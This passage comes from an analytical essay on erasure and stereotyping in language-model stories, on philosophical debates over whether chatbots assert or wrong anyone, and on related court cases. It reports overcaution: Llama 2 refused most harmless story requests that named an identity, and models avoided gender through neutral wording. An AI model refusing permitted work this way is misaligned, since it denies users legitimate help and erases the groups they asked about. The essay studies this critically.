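| Equal shares for ten groups (10%) | 100 | 0.04 | Almost absent |
| A guaranteed minimum of 1% | 10 | 0.4 | Below the minimum |

Chance can't explain the shortfall against the population. If each story had a 2% chance of featuring a judge from the group, only about one in 67,000 sets of 1,000 would contain four or fewer such stories. A teacher who read 100 of the stories could not detect the shortfall, though, because even at the full 2%, about 13% of such batches would contain no judge from the group.

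The choice matters in practice. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked each of six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to create a character who is a chief executive in the United States, and repeated the request 30 times. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women are 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of residents, and an equal split would make them 50.0%.

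For invented characters, Zheng and colleagues favour matching the country's population over matching the people who currently hold the role. A made-up judge isn't a sample from the real judges, so no single story can get the judge's ethnicity wrong. Across a thousand stories, though, the choice of characters distributes the chance to be imagined as a judge. A story set in a country represents that country's public, and every member has an equal claim on that chance unless someone can give a reason for treating them differently. Zheng and colleagues don't count the make-up of the judiciary as such a reason, because it results partly from unequal schooling, barriers to promotion and discrimination. Making the stories match the judiciary is a choice to reflect those inequalities, which can be right for a simulation of the workforce or a historical reconstruction.

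A defender of the job statistics could reply that readers learn about the world from fiction, so a thousand stories full of judges from the group would hide how few there are. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) also warn of "diversity washing", which signals inclusion without reflecting real proportions. But they too treat employment figures as a description, not an ideal.

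A different problem with equal shares is that they depend on how people are grouped. If someone splits the ten groups into twenty, the expected number of stories about each falls from 100 to 50, though nothing has changed for the people in them. A guaranteed minimum requires someone to decide which groups get it, how high it is and whose share shrinks to make room. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) considers using what human writers produce as the baseline, such as the split between male and female leads in Netflix sitcoms. This would show whether models make matters worse, but it would not count a model's neglect of a group as erasure if human writers had neglected that group as much.

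Zheng and colleagues present the claim about a country's public as a premise and don't claim to have proved that the population is the right baseline. The population is a sensible default for stories about nobody in particular, but it does little for a very small group. If one person in a thousand belongs to a group, a model that matches the population perfectly will leave the group out of 999 stories in every 1,000, and most children will never read the one that includes it. A guaranteed minimum is easier to defend for groups that small.

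To see how much the baseline matters, Zheng and colleagues generated 51,840 characters in six roles and twelve places. They compared the mix of ethnicities, religions and sexual orientations with each baseline by a standard measure of how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Compared with the population, the six models scored between 0.508 and 0.606, which is far from a match. When the researchers compared the same characters with equal shares instead, the score for a given role and place moved by about 0.3 on average. Depending on the cut-off, between 12.8% and 40.0% of the results changed from acceptable to unacceptable or the reverse. The prompts told the models to state each character's ethnicity,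 religion and orientation, so the scores don't show whom the models write about without that instruction.

Official statistics can be a misleading baseline for measuring erasure. Van der Linden and colleagues had four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, write 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 American occupations. On average, white workers' share of the profiles was 31 percentage points below their real share, and Black workers' share was 9 points below. The gap for Black workers is arguably more serious, because they are a much smaller part of the workforce and almost vanished from many occupations. The researchers also report a near-complete erasure of mixed-race people, who made up under 1% of the profiles, while official data imply that about 33% of cooks have more than one racial label. Much of that gap probably arises because American labour statistics record Hispanic ethnicity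 separately from race. They count a white Hispanic cook under both headings, which isn't what most people mean by mixed race.

### Half a million stories

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, studied who appears in stories written by language models when the prompt names no ethnicity, gender or sexuality. They collected the stories between August and November 2023 from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, all now obsolete. The prompts covered 50 situations at school, at work and in relationships. Each situation had a neutral version, such as "an American student who excels in science class", and a version with two unequal characters, such as "an American star student who mentors a struggling student in science class". Each model wrote 1,000 stories per prompt, for a total of 500,000 stories.

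They took each character's gender from pronouns and titles, and estimated race from first names, mainly using the records of 27 million Florida voters who had stated their own race. Most names count towards several groups at once. A Sarah, for example, adds 0.749 to the total for white characters, because the estimated chance that a Sarah is white is 74.9%. The researchers then calculated two ratios:

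- representation = share of characters in the neutral stories ÷ share of the US population
- subordination = share of subordinate characters ÷ share of dominant characters

In the neutral stories, between 71.0% and 84.1% of characters were white, depending on the model and setting. Every other racial group fell short of its share of the population. In the stories about work, the median representation ratio was 0.66 for Pacific Islanders and 0.22 for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent. Women appeared slightly more often than their share of the population would predict, while non-binary characters appeared about a tenth as often as theirs would. Fewer than 3% of the romantic couples were anything other than a man and a woman.

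When the prompt called for someone who needed help, the missing groups appeared. These are the counts for some common names in the school stories, across all five models:

| Name | Neutral story | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
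| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

Amari, a mostly Black name, is an exception that comes entirely from PaLM 2. Overall, Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern characters were more often subordinate than dominant in 104 of 120 combinations of model, setting, race and gender, compared with 1 of 30 for white characters.

Shieh and colleagues report that some groups were over a thousand times more likely to be portrayed as subordinate than as dominant. These ratios are unstable because their denominators are very small. In the short version of the study, Claude cast Juan as the struggling student 1,380 times and as the star once. Two more stories with Juan as the star would have cut the ratio from 1,380 to 460, though the direction of the result is not in doubt. Guessing race from names is also crude, since it counts a Black girl called Sarah as mostly white. But the stories usually gave no surname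 and often no other clue, so a child reading one may have only the first name to judge by.

The subordination ratio needs no outside baseline, an advantage that Shieh and colleagues don't stress. It compares one role with another in the same stories, so it doesn't depend on what share of characters someone thinks should be Latino. No school statistics would justify 37 struggling Marias for every star, even if many Latino pupils in America do struggle at school.

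The word "American" in every prompt could also explain this. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, searched the same stories for nationalities. They then collected 292,500 new stories from GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from 2025, using prompts that each named one of 195 countries. They found that characters from poorer and formerly colonised countries were rare in neutral stories and over fifty times as likely to be subordinate as dominant. Bias in favour of the United States persisted when the prompt named another country. But only 172 of the new stories contained a character from a country other than the one in the prompt, so they are weak evidence about newer models.

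### Silence as a safety measure

The best recent evidence of omission comes from *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley and colleagues, 2026), in which six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, continued stories about a talking animal, such as a bear or a mouse, whose sex the prompt didn't give. Of 23,800 stories, 9,673 had a male animal and 513 had a female one. Mistral's model wrote nine stories with a female lead, and the lead was a cat in all nine.

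Only 5% of the animals that the models gave a gender were female, which is so low that the choice of baseline hardly matters. An equal split would make half of them female. According to ScienceAlert, an analysis of 300 popular children's books found about two male animals for every female one, which would make about a third of them female.

In the other 57% of the stories, the models avoided gender by writing "it" or repeating "the bear". The researchers suspect that companies use neutral wording to avoid bias, though they can't see how most of these models were trained. If so, this approach has still left thousands of male animals and almost no female ones.

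Training a model to avoid a subject can remove people more directly. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024) asked Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 for stories and descriptions of people in ordinary situations such as going shopping. The model refused 3.9% of prompts about "someone" or "a person", but 55.4% of prompts that named an identity, such as "a Muslim woman" or "a trans man". Both figures include partial refusals, some of which may have gone on to tell a story. The model's replies often appealed to respect or safety. Devinney and colleagues argue that this makes identity taboo and treats the person who asked as if they had done something improper.

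The refusals didn't simply follow the usual order of prejudice. The model refused requests for stories about "a man" least often (9.8%) and "a white Christian" most often (92.2%). But a model that refuses requests for both white Christians and Black Muslims removes far more of the Black Muslims, even if refusing both could be defended as even-handed. This is because characters in the stories about "someone" tended to be white, straight and Christian, whereas Black Muslims mostly appear only when somebody asks for them.

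The same researchers tested GPT-SW3, a Swedish model without that safety training, and the results show why companies want such training. The model readily wrote about race but produced slurs and a lot of stereotyped violence. In stories of violent crime where the other person was not explicitly of the same race, the main character was the attacker in 78 of 93 stories about Black people and 60 of 93 about white people. The model also declined one request for a story about non-binary people on the grounds that "they are not real", which is an erasing act even under Corvi and colleagues' narrow definition.

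Both models are old and small, and current assistants probably refuse far fewer harmless requests. But a company can usually reduce the number of offensive sentences about a group by having its model write less about that group. The guardrails described earlier, which flagged sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people, suggest that the underlying problem persists in systems newer than Llama 2.

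### Unwanted visibility

Maria appears in 14,494 of the school stories, so counting appearances would not reveal that Latina girls who do well are missing. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic in the study by van der Linden and colleagues, so Hispanic people are clearly not absent from those profiles. On Liu and colleagues' definition, the target in such cases is the ordinary or successful lives of the group's members, rather than the group itself.

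Rarer groups can also be confined to narrow roles. Shieh and colleagues found that openly gay and transgender characters most often appeared as people who had lost their homes after coming out, and were usually rescued by a kind social worker. Of 13 stories that mentioned Inuit people, 12 featured a sick Inuit patient. Of 109 that mentioned Native Americans, 68 did so only as a topic for a history class.

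If a company responded by making such characters more frequent, its model would mostly produce more patients and homeless teenagers, much as the models in *More of the Same* wrote about more women but described them in the same terms as before. Cutting the sad stories would be no better, because some parents do throw gay children out, and charities that house them need people to know it. The alternative is to keep some of these stories and also write about gay teenagers with ordinary problems, such as losing a football match.

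Making a group more visible sometimes serves other people's purposes. Nguyen and colleagues describe a pilot project that trained immigration officers by having them interview AI-generated refugee characters. The US Department of Homeland Security announced in October 2024 that it had completed the pilot. The project made refugees more visible to the officers, but no refugee got to speak to them. Liu and colleagues cite Anna Lauren Hoffmann's warning that talk of inclusion can weaken challenges to injustice. For example, a company could put a Traveller in every tenth story while pubs continued to refuse Travellers service.

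A group may also want some things about it left out. Travellers have their own language, Gammon or Cant, which they have traditionally used partly to keep settled people from understanding them. The worksheet doesn't mention it. A critic might want the worksheet to teach a few words, since Liu and colleagues count languages among the things a text can erase, and governments have often tried to suppress minority languages. But a Traveller mother might be appalled at the idea of thirty settled children practising them.

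If the worksheet said that Travellers have their own language, it would work against the old policy of absorbing them into the settled population. But if it also listed words from that language, it would override a choice Travellers have made about who may learn them. So the worksheet may wrong Travellers by not mentioning the language, but not by leaving out its vocabulary.

Travellers may disagree among themselves about whether Gammon should be taught, and some would be glad to see it taught. A group's wish for silence also can't decide the matter when silence would harm some of its members, as in Fraser's example of the religious minority. This would apply to a church that wanted nobody to mention abuse by its clergy, but it doesn't apply to Gammon. However, scholars began publishing lists of Gammon words in the nineteenth century, so an assistant can probably supply some to any teacher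 who asks, whatever Travellers would prefer.

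## Who is speaking when no person wrote the text

To stereotype people, or to leave them out, is to do something to them. When it happens in a newspaper column, readers know which columnist did it. With the worksheet on Irish Travellers they don't, and a sceptic may conclude that nobody did anything to Travellers at all. Set out in steps, the sceptic's argument looks like this:

1. Only an agent can wrong a group, by acting in some way or by holding some attitude.
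2. A language model is not that kind of agent.
3. No person performed the act either, because no person wrote or chose the words.
4. So the text wrongs nobody.

People who find the argument obvious tend to leave out step 3, which is the easiest step to attack. The argument also allows that text can do harm. The sceptic compares the worksheet to a slate that slides off a roof and breaks a Traveller's arm without wronging anyone.

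### Wrongs without a wrongdoer

Some philosophers would reject step 1. Holdier and Weirich, in *AI Romance and Misogyny*, use Katharine Jenkins's idea of ontic injustice, which occurs when society makes someone a member of a social kind and membership partly consists of restrictions that wrong them. For much of the nineteenth century, for example, English law gave a husband control of most of his wife's property. A woman who married under that law suffered an injustice simply by becoming a wife, even if her husband was generous and the judges who had shaped the law were long dead.

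Being a Traveller in Ireland may be similar, if part of being one is that publicans turn you away and teachers expect little of you. A generated paragraph could help sustain those expectations without anyone intending it. But the injustice then lies in the whole arrangement, which the paragraph supports only slightly, so Jenkins's idea doesn't show that the paragraph itself wrongs Travellers.

People also keep such arrangements going. A geography book from 1890 that describes Travellers as vagrants, and whose author and publisher are dead, seems to wrong nobody while it sits in an attic. If a school sets it for homework, Travellers have a complaint against the school. Those who reject step 1 therefore often end up looking for whoever keeps a text in use, which is really a challenge to step 3.

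### Is a model an agent?

According to Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List counts something as an intentional agent if it represents the world, has something like motives, and interacts with its surroundings on the basis of both. List, writing in 2020, did not say which AI systems qualified. An assistant that looks things up, carries out a plan and corrects its own mistakes is a much better candidate than any system available then.

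But a cat also meets List's conditions, and it doesn't wrong the mouse it kills. To wrong someone, an agent presumably has to be able to recognise that others have claims on it and act accordingly. Current assistants at least write as though they can. If the teacher in Cork asks why "find it hard to fit in with modern life" might demean Travellers, the assistant will probably give a good answer and suggest a better sentence. People disagree about whether it is then responding to reasons or only producing the words that someone responding to reasons would write.

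The legal scholar Garvey thinks the gap between people and machines is smaller than people like to believe, because unconscious emotion drives a lot of human speech. Brown replies that people can still endorse or reject their words, even if they often don't, and doubts that AI systems can endorse anything. This answers Garvey well enough but is less decisive about models, because an assistant that withdraws a sentence under criticism behaves much like someone who can endorse or reject their words.

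Even if the assistant turned out to be capable of wronging people, Travellers would gain little by blaming it. It has no money to compensate them with, and its apology would reach only one user in one conversation.

### The words, the act and the effects

Most writers on step 2 have asked the narrower question of whether a model can perform the acts that people perform by speaking. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people promise, warn and name ships by uttering words, and philosophers call these speech acts. Corvi and colleagues explain Austin's scheme with the question "Can you pass the salt?" The speaker utters certain words in a certain order (the locutionary act) and, in doing so, makes a request (the illocutionary act). In response, someone might pass the salt, pass the pepper or pour the salt on the floor (the perlocutionary effects). "This food needs salt!" can make the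 same request in different words.

The sceptic can accept that the worksheet includes the words "find it hard to fit in with modern life" and that those words may affect what thirty children come to think and do. The disagreement is about whether somebody also performed an act, such as belittling Travellers.

Many philosophers hold that language gets its meaning from what speakers intend. Chatbots may intend nothing, so their words may mean nothing. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbots' sentences do have meanings and can be true or false, without assuming that chatbots perform speech acts. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also think the sentences have their ordinary meanings, but conclude that philosophy of language must be completely rethought so that it no longer centres on human beings. The 2026 paper questions whether such a rethink would preserve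 what philosophers already understand about communication. On either view, a chatbot's sentence such as "Traditionally they moved from place to place" can be true even if nobody has claimed it.

### What it takes to assert something

If the assistant can perform any speech act, it is most likely assertion, which means putting something forward as true. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) require that an asserter produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and that the agents it deals with be able to sanction it. They add the second requirement because assertion is a social practice with rules. For example, if a man keeps telling his neighbours false things, they stop believing him, and this matters to him.

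A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model fine-tuned to give answers that are correct or match its sources may meet the first requirement but fails the second. Butlin and Viebahn divide sanctioning into three parts: hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow, two chatbots they discuss, fail the third part even if users' feedback changes their answers, because they have no interests and so nothing can be bad for them. Brown gives the example of a broken thermometer, which people stop trusting without punishing it.

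The second requirement may seem too strict. A woman on her deathbed who tells her son where she hid the money has no further use for credibility, yet she clearly asserts something. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that she has interests and belongs to a community that could sanction her, even if it no longer has time to do so. It is less clear that models have no interests. If having interests depends on consciousness, then whether models can assert anything depends on whether they are conscious, and Brown quotes Eric Schwitzgebel as saying that neither experts nor the public can tell.

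Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same verdict by asking whether a speaker cares about the hearer. In ordinary cooperative conversation, speakers have what Almotahari calls discursive respect. They are disposed to take their partner's goal into account when deciding what to say, and then to act on that. A local who gives a tourist directions thinks about where the tourist wants to go. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

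- Respect within a joint project calls for respect in return, and someone who takes it without returning it is mooching.
- People do not owe language models this kind of respect.
- So language models do not have it for people, and cannot be cooperative speakers.
- Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do in the best cases, which requires the ability to cooperate.
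- So language models cannot make assertions.

An obvious reply is that if an airport employee's announcement of a gate change is an assertion, the same announcement by a computer over the same loudspeaker should be one too, since passengers learn the same thing from both. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who raise this case, call such computer speech "quasi-assertion". Almotahari thinks the term doesn't help. If quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models can't do it, and if it doesn't, it is a different way of passing on knowledge from assertion, perhaps more like that of a reliable clock.

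The weak point in Almotahari's argument is the step from what people owe models to what models are like. Anyone who thinks an assistant really takes its users' goals into account will also doubt that people owe it nothing, and will say the argument assumes its conclusion.

Butlin and Viebahn, like Almotahari, make assertion depend on something other than intelligence. On these views, language models don't assert because nothing matters to them, or because they don't care about the person asking. A model that knew far more about Travellers than any teacher would therefore be no closer to asserting anything. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find the considerations on both sides too strong to dismiss and call chatbots "proto-assertors", placing them somewhere between an assertor and a thermometer. This fits how people treat chatbots, but it leaves open whether a proto-assertor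 can wrong anyone.

### Speaking on someone's behalf

If the assistant doesn't assert anything itself, perhaps the company asserts things through it. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argue that such systems speak for the engineers who designed them, and Philip Nickel calls it "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for a promise. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that this proxy account fails for sophisticated chatbots.

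Löhr starts from the fact that speech creates obligations to particular people. Someone who tells a neighbour that the bank opens on Sundays is answerable to that neighbour, not to the whole town, for whether it is true. A promise to mow the neighbour's lawn likewise creates an obligation to that neighbour. The proxy account works well when a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and gets socks, because Amazon owes the apology. But Löhr doubts that such an order involves any speech act, since the customer might as well have clicked a button on a website.

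Löhr then imagines Alexa 2.0, a home assistant sold on the understanding that it will need about a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and explain that the device is still learning, that they can't control exactly what it does, and that the owner knew this when buying it. Alexa can say sorry, but it seems unable to have obligations, and the company doesn't have the obligation a person would have taken on by saying "Ok, sure!" Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. Earlier writers had mostly looked for responsibility gaps in accidents with self-driving cars, where strangers can also demand an answer, but here the missing obligation is to the person in the conversation.

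People must then either widen the concept of responsibility so that a chatbot can bear some, or conclude that chatbots don't speak, leaving us without words for what they do. Löhr prefers to widen the concept.

The second option is less alarming than Löhr suggests. People say that a clock tells the time without believing that it owes them the truth, and they could talk about chatbots just as loosely. Löhr might reply that chatbots, unlike clocks, apologise and promise to do better. But a chatbot's apology has no consequences for the chatbot, which is also what one would expect if it only imitated speech.

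The example also depends heavily on the device learning from its owner. The assistant in Cork got the phrase "love of horses" from the company's training, not from the teacher, and thousands of other teachers get the same phrase. Löhr himself says that Amazon becomes responsible when bad behaviour continues after the learning period, because it has then sold a defective product.

More importantly, Löhr's gap concerns obligations to the person in the conversation, and the assistant was talking to the teacher about Travellers. If a guide tells tourists that the locals are thieves, the tourists can complain that the guide misled them. The locals have a separate complaint, which doesn't depend on any promise to them and which a bystander could raise on their behalf. Löhr accepts that companies are responsible when their chatbots produce racist or sexist remarks. So even if there is a gap, it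 mainly affects the teacher's complaint, and Travellers can still complain to the company.

### Insults without malice

In 2025 a Turkish court blocked access to Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, after it generated insulting text about the country's president. Aytekin (2025), in *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?*, argues that Grok can't have insulted anyone, because an insulter must intend to cause offence, understand what the words mean and connote, and have conscious feelings such as contempt. In Aytekin's view, a language model meets none of these conditions, so a slur it generates only resembles an insult.

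Even so, Aytekin thinks people are right to be offended. A slur can frighten or humiliate its target whatever produced it, and a model's slurs are evidence of prejudice in its training text and of carelessness at the company. Aytekin also mentions the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author J. W. Sanders, who hold that a system can be a moral agent without a mind if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. If someone uses a model to flood a stranger with abuse, that person is the one insulting the stranger.

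The harassment case seems clearly right, but the requirement of intention is too strong. A settled woman who tells a Traveller family that their home is surprisingly clean has insulted them, though she meant it as praise. Much of the "benevolent" language that models produce is insulting in the same way. So the assistant's lack of malice doesn't prove that its text can't insult.

The visitor is blameworthy because she could have thought about how her words would sound. Nobody could do that when the assistant produced its paragraph, but people at the company had a similar opportunity earlier, when they decided what to test. Aytekin therefore seems right to direct the offence at them. Bad effects alone would not justify offence. If Scrabble tiles fell from the bag and spelled a slur, a player might be shocked but would have nobody to resent. A model's slur isn't that kind of accident, because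 the model produces the word as a result of people having used it.

### Ranking people and the authority to do it

Some speech acts change people's standing directly. When a referee calls a player offside, the player is offside for the purposes of the game, and when a parent sets a bedtime, staying up becomes forbidden. Austin called the first kind verdictives and the second exercitives. In 1993 the philosopher Rae Langton argued that pornography can do both, ranking women as inferior and making it permissible to treat them badly. On this view, pornography can itself subordinate women, whatever it later causes its viewers to do.

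Referees and parents, however, have authority. A fan who yells "offside!" from the stands changes nothing about the game. Ishani Maitra named this the authority problem, and it is a hard one for anyone who thinks that ordinary bigots or pornographers subordinate people by speaking.

Holdier and Weirich apply Langton's argument to apps that offer an AI girlfriend. The user chooses her name, looks and personality, sometimes with a slider that runs from "shy" to "flirty", and she never loses interest or leaves. They argue that such an app ranks women as non-player characters, the figures in a video game who exist only to serve the player, and gives men permission to treat a partner as something made to order. They think this wrongs actual women even if no user behaves worse because of it, much as racist propaganda wrongs the people it caricatures.

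Holdier and Weirich think the whole romance system can communicate through a chatbot even if the chatbot itself says nothing, much as a transport authority gives orders through a traffic light that can't speak. They suggest three possible sources of the system's authority.

One possible source of authority is popularity. Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot, had over 660 million users by 2020, and an app that widely used might set the standard for what people expect of a partner. But people also use Xiaoice for other purposes, as Holdier and Weirich acknowledge, and popularity isn't the same as authority. Millions of people read horoscopes, for example, without thinking that astrologers have the authority to decide whom they may marry.

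Authority can also come from someone who already has it. Holdier and Weirich suggest that Google or Meta could give romance apps some authority by promoting them. This explains the worksheet better than it explains the apps, because a teacher has authority over what counts as a right answer. Suppose the teacher then sets a quiz asking for two things Travellers are known for. "Family values and horses" gets full marks, and a Traveller pupil who writes "boxing and music" gets none. The teacher has made the paragraph work much like a referee's ruling within that classroom.

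The third source of authority is silence. In Maitra's example, a man on a crowded subway train tells an Arab woman to go home, nobody objects, and the passengers' silence gives him the authority he had only pretended to have. Holdier and Weirich think that users of romance apps do something similar when they accept the app's terms and start moving the sliders. But silence seems to authorise too much. Michael Barnes points out that an angry young man could shout the same sort of thing at someone old and rich, and the rich man would keep his standing however quiet the other passengers were. So the way society already treats Arabs must be part of what lowers the woman's standing.

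### Changing the rules without authority

Mary Kate McGowan, a philosopher at Wellesley College, thinks that speakers often need no authority to change norms, because every remark in a conversation slightly changes what it is acceptable to say next. In an example from Holdier and Weirich, once a guest at a holiday dinner mentions that the yams are burnt, the others can mention it too without causing fresh offence. The main case in McGowan's *Beyond Speech Acts* (2022) is a young white man who tells an Asian woman in the street that he lost his job because of "your virus". McGowan argues that understanding such remarks requires looking beyond intended speech acts to changes in norms that speakers neither intend nor fully notice.

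This account suits generated text better than Langton's does. The phrase "find it hard to fit in with modern life" presupposes that Travellers stand outside modern life. If the teacher reads it aloud and nobody objects, a pupil can ask why Travellers don't just modernise, and the question will seem reasonable. The rules of the discussion have changed, although the assistant had no authority and, on most views, no intentions.

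McGowan's speakers, however, are people. The man in the street doesn't need to intend to change any norms, but he does intend to speak to the woman. It is unclear whether the account extends to text that nobody intended to utter. It probably does if listeners treat the text as a contribution to the conversation, because they are the ones who adjust what they regard as acceptable. Monti (2026) takes a compatible view in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, arguing that chatbots are not communicative agents by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's standards but still affect the communicative agency of the people who talk to them.

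McGowan's theory therefore explains how text without a speaker can make a group's situation a little worse, but it doesn't identify who is responsible for that. In the case of the romance apps, employees are responsible because they chose to build in the sliders and the girlfriend who never leaves. Nobody at the company in the worksheet case chose the horses, so Holdier and Weirich's argument from design applies to that case only in part. They also make a broader argument from American broadcasting rules, which hold a broadcaster responsible when a guest swears on live television. The broadcaster controls the transmission, though not what the guest says, and a company that offers an assistant to schools is in much the same position.

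### Acts that readers supply

All this is a problem for Corvi and colleagues, who define stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as illocutionary acts. They think a model has no intentions, so they treat the purpose a reader infers from its words as the act.

Corvi and colleagues' definitions don't fit well with the idea that a system itself performs speech acts. They say stereotyping is usually a "representative", a speech act that commits the speaker to a belief. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that models can't assert, a model probably can't take on that commitment. Corvi and colleagues' list of demeaning and erasing acts includes threats and promises, yet they also describe an argument by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that language systems shouldn't produce promises, because the systems can't keep them beyond the conversation. For similar reasons, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rule out expressions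 of feeling by systems that have no inner life, and declarations by systems that have no authority to make them. Corvi and colleagues add stereotyping, demeaning and erasing acts to the things a system should never produce. That may be good advice to developers, but it doesn't show that the system has performed an act.

Changing the definition of a demeaning output would solve most of this problem. The term would mean a text that a competent reader would take to demean a group if a person had written it. Researchers could keep sorting outputs into the same categories, and the counts would hardly change.

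They would still have to decide which reader counts as competent. The teacher in Cork took the paragraph as plain description, but a Traveller parent may well take its last sentence as a put-down. If each reader's interpretation settles what the sentence does, it demeans Travellers for some readers and not for others. A better standard is a reader who knows how Irish officials used to write about Travellers, since that reader can notice what the teacher missed. Even then, the classification would describe only the text and couldn't establish that somebody wronged Travellers, so it doesn't answer the sceptic.

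### The people who pass the text on

Step 3 of the sceptic's argument, that no person performed the act because no person wrote or chose the words, poorly describes what happened in Cork. The teacher read the paragraph, approved it and handed it to thirty children as something to learn. Butlin and Viebahn allow that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy, and this looks like such a case. Brown describes Fisher's view that users of language models have too little control over the details to be the sole authors of what they produce. But a teacher who hands out a photocopied encyclopaedia page vouches for it to the class without being its author.

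The teacher may have a decent excuse, because they had little time and no reason to suspect a polite paragraph. A firm that sells the assistant to schools has a weaker excuse, because it knows children will read the output and it can test what the assistant writes about minorities before signing up any school. The developer also knows how it trained the model and can change it.

Developers can reply that they neither control nor foresee what a model will write, a point the philosopher Andreas Matthias made about learning machines in 2004. This is largely true of any single sentence but much less true of a pattern. Before a release, a company can ask the model for a thousand paragraphs about Travellers and count how many mention horses and how many mention discrimination. If it has done so, or if Travellers have written in with examples, it can no longer say that the result was unforeseeable.

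The company's wrong would then differ from the prejudiced columnist's, because nobody at the company need have thought ill of Travellers. The company sold descriptions of Travellers to schools and either failed to check them or checked and changed nothing.

The sceptic's view still holds in some cases. Suppose that in his free time a boy asks an assistant about an obscure village, and it produces a strange slur on the villagers that never recurs and that no test could have been expected to catch. No teacher has vouched for it, and the company took reasonable care. The villagers have had bad luck, but it is hard to name anyone who has wronged them. The worksheet paragraph is different because it is ordinary and predictable, and adults handed it out.

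### Missing speakers in court

Courts and legal scholars have faced the same difficulty. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib argues that the First Amendment to the US Constitution does not protect a chatbot's output, because no one with speech rights is communicating. The developers aren't communicating, since they built a system that can express almost anything, including opinions they would reject. Salib compares them to parents, who don't speak whenever their child does. Users aren't communicating either, because they want an answer they didn't already have. The model has no constitutional rights, and a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it. Salib accepts that listeners still have a protected interest in hearing the model's output.

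A federal judge in Florida took a similar view in May 2025, in a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies. Judge Anne Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News, and she was "not prepared" to hold that they were "at this stage" of the case. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to a news report on Middle Tennessee State University's website. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman finds this odd, because a company that is neither the listener nor the publisher has no clear role in a dispute about speech. The parties later settled.

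American law has not settled this question. At a panel in Congress in September 2026, recorded by NetCaucus (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do to build chatbots is expressive, but neither extreme position is right. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University has told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a shield.

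A court can also hold a company liable for generated text without deciding who spoke. In June 2026 the Munich Regional Court I held Google liable for errors in the AI answers it displays, the German news portal freenet.de reported in *Landgericht* (2026). This is harder when liability depends on the defendant's state of mind. An American public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over statements that its AI tools generated. Starbuck's side has an unusual theory of how to prove malice, which relies on chatbot output that allegedly implicates Google.

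None of these cases would help Travellers much. Starbuck can sue because the statements were about him. Defamation law generally protects people whom a statement identifies, and a statement about Travellers in general doesn't identify any particular Traveller.

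## Testimonial injustice: whose word is doubted

A Traveller who can't sue over the worksheet can still contradict it. Suppose a mother finds it in her son's schoolbag and tells the teacher it's wrong to say that Travellers "find it hard to fit in", because publicans and landlords keep them out. If the teacher dismisses this because he thinks Travellers always blame other people, he commits what Fricker calls testimonial injustice.

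One of Fricker's own examples comes from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Dyck (2025), in *Credibility excess as an epistemic injustice*, retells the scene, in which Marge Sherwood tells Herbert Greenleaf that Tom Ripley murdered his son. Greenleaf answers that there is female intuition, and then there are facts. Fricker's account has four conditions:

1. A speaker tells someone something. Marge accuses Ripley.
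2. A hearer judges how far to believe it. Greenleaf does this.
3. The hearer gives the speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. This is a credibility deficit.
4. Prejudice about the speaker's social identity causes the deficit. Greenleaf thinks that women go by emotion rather than reason.

Doubting someone's word is therefore not enough to make a testimonial injustice. Hummel points out that some people, such as known liars, deserve little credibility. Airline passengers suffer no injustice when the crew ignores their views on how to fly the plane, an example Hummel takes from the philosopher Morten Fibieger Byskov.

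Fricker uses "identity prejudice" to mean a judgement about people as members of a social type that resists contrary evidence because the person making it is emotionally invested in it. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, imagines someone who refuses to believe that her companion has done the dishes because she is convinced that the companion never cleans up. Mollema counts this as testimonial injustice, but the example falls outside Fricker's central case because the prejudice concerns one person rather than a social type.

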